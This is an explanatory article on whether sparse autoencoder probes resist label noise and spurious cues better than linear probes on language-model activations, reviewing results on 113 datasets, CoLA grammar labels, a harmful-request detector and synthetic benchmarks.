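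The most studied source of label-free features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero. Its encoder computes *f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where σ sets negative or small values to zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activations as *Df* + *d*. The SAE is trained to keep both the squared reconstruction error and the number of nonzero entries in *f* small. The entries of *f* are called latents, and the columns of *D*, one per latent, are called the dictionary.

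Unlike PCA, an SAE can find far more directions than the activations have dimensions. This is useful if the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly (called superposition). PCA might drop a rare concept because it contributes little variance, but an SAE could still give that concept its own latent.

### Why a dictionary might resist wrong labels

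In their post on SAE probes, Subhash and Josh give the example of judging whether sentences are grammatical. If one latent represents grammaticality, a probe limited to a few latents can use that one but has few others with which to fit wrong labels. Without a regularisation penalty, a linear probe on the raw activations could generally memorise any set of labels, because the model they studied has about 3,500 activations per token in each layer and they used at most 1,024 training texts.

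Choosing the few latents still requires labels. The usual method picks the latents whose average values differ most between the two classes. Suppose the classes are equally common and a share η of the labels is flipped at random. A share η of the examples in each recorded class then belongs to the other class, so the difference between the averages is multiplied by 1 − 2η. This factor is the same for every latent, so with unlimited data the ranking does not change.

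With 1,024 texts, chance also affects which latents rank highest. Suppose a latent's class averages differ by one standard deviation. At 40% label noise, the expected difference falls to 0.2 standard deviations, while the typical chance difference for an irrelevant latent is about 0.06. If the SAE has 16,384 latents, all equally variable, about 22 irrelevant ones would exceed 0.2 by chance, so the useful latent would drop out of the top 16 but stay in the top 128.

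This reasoning applies to random errors, not to spurious cues. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as true ones. If final punctuation predicts the label in training, a punctuation latent will differ greatly between the classes, and the method will select it.

### Random label flips on 113 datasets

The full paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared the two kinds of probe on 113 two-class tasks. Some tasks are easy, such as detecting the phrase "living room", and others are hard, such as telling front-page headlines from other headlines. Most of the experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

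There were five baseline methods, all applied to the raw activations:

- logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights
- logistic regression on the leading principal components, between 1 and 100 of them
- a vote among nearest neighbours
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the classes. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

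For most of the comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation AUC for each task, as a practitioner might, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test AUC. With clean labels and plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help when training data were scarce or one class was rare.

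That procedure relies on validation data that resemble the test data. In the label-noise experiment, some validation labels are flipped too, but the test labels are clean. On average, random flips do not make the worse method score higher, but they make the better one hard to identify. If the classes are equally common and a fraction η of the labels is flipped, a probe with a true AUC of *A* has an expected AUC of η + (1 − 2η)*A* on the noisy labels. At 40% noise, probes with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would score about 0.59 and 0.58. The validation set has about 205 texts, so chance typically moves each score by about 0.04.

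Kantamneni and colleagues therefore fixed the methods in advance. They compared logistic regression on the raw activations with one SAE probe at 11 noise levels from 0 to 50%. The SAE probe used 128 latents from the 16,000-latent SAE. It was no better on average at any noise level. It had the higher test AUC on many datasets, but it performed worse as noise increased. SAE probes also gave no advantage under label noise on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

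They do not report separate results for PCA regression under label noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether PCA protects a probe against flipped labels. With clean labels, logistic regression on the raw activations was most often the best baseline. Its penalty on squared weights probably already favors high-variance directions to some extent, as PCA does.

The experiment also tests only part of the problem of label noise and spurious features. Its training and test texts come from the same source, so a probe that relies on a spurious cue loses no accuracy on the test texts. Grunenwald and colleagues used test texts in which the spurious words pointed to the wrong class, so relying on those words did lower a probe's accuracy.

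### An advantage that disappeared

Subhash and Josh had initially reached the opposite conclusion about label noise. On more than 60 datasets, they compared logistic regression with a probe on 100 latents from the million-latent SAE. The SAE probe did better on more than 40% of the datasets at 30% noise and on more than 60% at higher noise levels. Its largest gains were on tasks that involve detecting whether a fixed phrase occurs in the text, where the SAE often had a latent that detected the phrase very precisely.

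That post now opens with a note withdrawing its conclusion. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh explain that they had taken the best result on the test data. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better, so they think the earlier wins were probably due to chance. The later head-to-head comparison also used more datasets, a smaller SAE and a different penalty, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. SAE probes may have a real advantage on some noisy datasets, but it is of little practical use to someone who cannot tell in advance which ones.

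A similar reversal occurred with probes that read every token instead of only the last. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline combine tokens too, using a learned weighted average.

### When the texts change

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on correct labels and tested them on eight datasets with altered texts. Three were translations into other languages, three changed the names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of standard language tests. The SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression on these datasets.

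The "living room" task shows one way this can happen. A single latent detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Subhash and Josh attribute such failures to the SAEs being trained mainly on English text. The latent is therefore not a core feature as Ye and colleagues define it, even though a person reading its description would call it relevant.

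Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether spurious latents were the cause by examining the top eight latents for each of three tasks. One language model described each latent based on texts that activate it, and another, OpenAI's o1, ranked the latents by relevance to the task. The table shows five of the eight latents for "living room".

| What the latent responds to, as described | Rank by relevance | AUC, English | AUC, French |
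|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations, and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Places in a house, such as the kitchen | 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent for computer systems looks spurious. It separates the English classes well, presumably because the sentences without the phrase were more often technical, but it does worse than chance in French. Yet keeping only the most relevant latent instead of all eight raised AUC in French by just 0.024. Pruning raised AUC by 0.052 on a second task but failed on the third, recognising politicians, which seems to need several latents. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious latents are not the main reason for the failures, and that the relevant latents do not generalise to the new texts. However, the relevance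 rankings are imperfect, since the latent ranked last had the highest AUC in French.

Smith and colleagues found a similar weakness on a more practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training) and new harmless requests that look harmful. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on data like the training set and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new ones.

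Part of the cause is that the SAE loses information. Smith and colleagues compared linear probes fitted to the original activations with probes fitted to the activations as rebuilt by the SAE. Using the rebuilt activations lowered AUC by only about 0.002 on test prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the new prompts. The drop on the new prompts was 0.039 after they trained the SAE further on chat data. An ordinary test set would therefore have shown little of this loss.

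The SAE indirectly helped the linear probe in this comparison. While inspecting the SAE's latents, the team noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they compared. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have learned these cues and done worse on the new prompts.

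Goodfire, a company that used SAE probes to find personal data, argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that recent evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly used good labels and texts that changed little. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, and its objection applies poorly to the comparison of 113 datasets, which included both flipped labels and altered texts. But the labels were flipped at random, and people's mistakes often follow a pattern.

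### Systematic errors in a grammar dataset

CoLA, a widely used collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not, contains accidental labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in their largest SAE that responds to ungrammatical text. It had an AUC of 0.76 on CoLA's labels, but many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go".

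They asked three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as the correct answer. The vote disagreed with CoLA's label on 25% of these sentences. They then trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression on the raw activations, a probe on 128 latents, and a classifier using only the grammar latent. All three agreed with the vote about equally often overall. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single-latent classifier did best, the 128-latent probe came second, and logistic regression did considerably worse.

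Random label errors would not produce this pattern, because nothing in a new sentence would indicate that its label was wrong, so a probe should be as accurate on mislabelled sentences as on the others. When errors follow a rule, for example if annotators tend to accept a certain odd construction, a flexible enough probe can learn the rule and repeat the mistake on new sentences. A single latent has only a threshold to adjust, so it cannot learn such a rule. Label-free features should therefore help most when label errors are systematic.

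There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. A classifier that predicts CoLA's labels well must do badly where those labels are wrong, and even a coin toss would be right on half of these sentences. The latent's overall accuracy shows that it does better than a coin toss, but also that it loses accuracy on the other sentences. If the classifiers agree with the vote equally often overall, the latent must lose about one point on the rest for every three points it gains on the mislabelled quarter.

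The vote is an imperfect standard too. In an earlier check, linguistics students' judgments of the sentences disagreed with the labels only 13% of the time. Subhash and Josh reported in their first post that the models' answers were sensitive to the prompt. The prompt in that post required correct punctuation, including a final full stop, so some of the disagreements may be about punctuation instead of grammar. The latent and the judges also all derive from language models, so they may share a standard of good grammar that differs from the annotators'.

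Logistic regression could also find bad labels. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for sentences labelled "grammatical" that it classified as ungrammatical with high confidence, and most of the top-ranked ones were ungrammatical. The single latent is better at classifying the mislabelled sentences, but either method works for finding them.

### A full stop as a spurious cue

Another of the 113 tasks is to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. One latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, although it responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the last token of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. The latent's score reflected this flaw in the dataset, and a probe that used the latent would fail on human text with normal punctuation.

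This latent's automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so finding the problem required reading the texts that activated it. Other latents may have similar problems. In three tasks on news article topics, one latent reached an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to text length.

A baseline logistic regression probe could also reveal the full stop as a spurious cue. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran theirs over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE much easier to use, because public tools for looking up latents already exist. They also suspect that the baseline would miss a spurious cue that was only the second or third most important, since a linear probe combines all its evidence into one score. An SAE may therefore help people find spurious features to remove from the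 data, even if SAE probes are no more robust on their own.

### Are the dictionaries good enough?

The case for SAE probes depends on latents corresponding to real concepts, which is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem by building artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and some occur together or only when others are present. They train SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and test how well each latent detects the feature it matches best.

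The benchmark scores detectors by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974. Because the labels were correct, the benchmark measures how far SAEs, which are trained without labels, fall short of probes trained on clean labels, but not how much label noise it would take for the SAEs to score higher.

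Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that making features occur together more often slightly lowered the SAEs' F1, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs mix correlated features into one latent. An SAE could therefore mix a core feature with a spurious one that usually accompanies it, even though it is trained without labels. A probe limited to that latent could not separate the two. The risk should be smaller if the SAE is trained on general text, where the two features may seldom occur together.

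Much of the information missing from a single latent may be in the dictionary's other latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares supervised probes on the raw activations of a protein-structure prediction model with the best single latent. For detecting helices, the probes had an F1 of 0.85 and the latent 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe trained on all the latents recovered about 97% of the raw probes' F1 in the same part of the model. But such a probe is no longer restricted to a few latents, and that restriction was supposed to keep it from fitting wrong labels.

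Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, defend the general approach and blame the way SAEs learn their dictionaries. They also argue that if a model's activations represent more concepts than they have dimensions, a boundary that is straight in the space of concepts may be curved in the space of activations. A linear probe can then work on familiar combinations of concepts but fail on new ones. They estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method but about 20,000 with a linear one.

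In their simulations, the nonlinear method recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations, when they supplied the true dictionary. It failed with an SAE's dictionary because many of its directions were substantially wrong. Solving for each text's active concepts separately, with a dictionary learned for that purpose, beat a common type of SAE on all eight datasets when applied to activations from Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, this approach was the only label-free method tested that also beat a probe on the raw activations.
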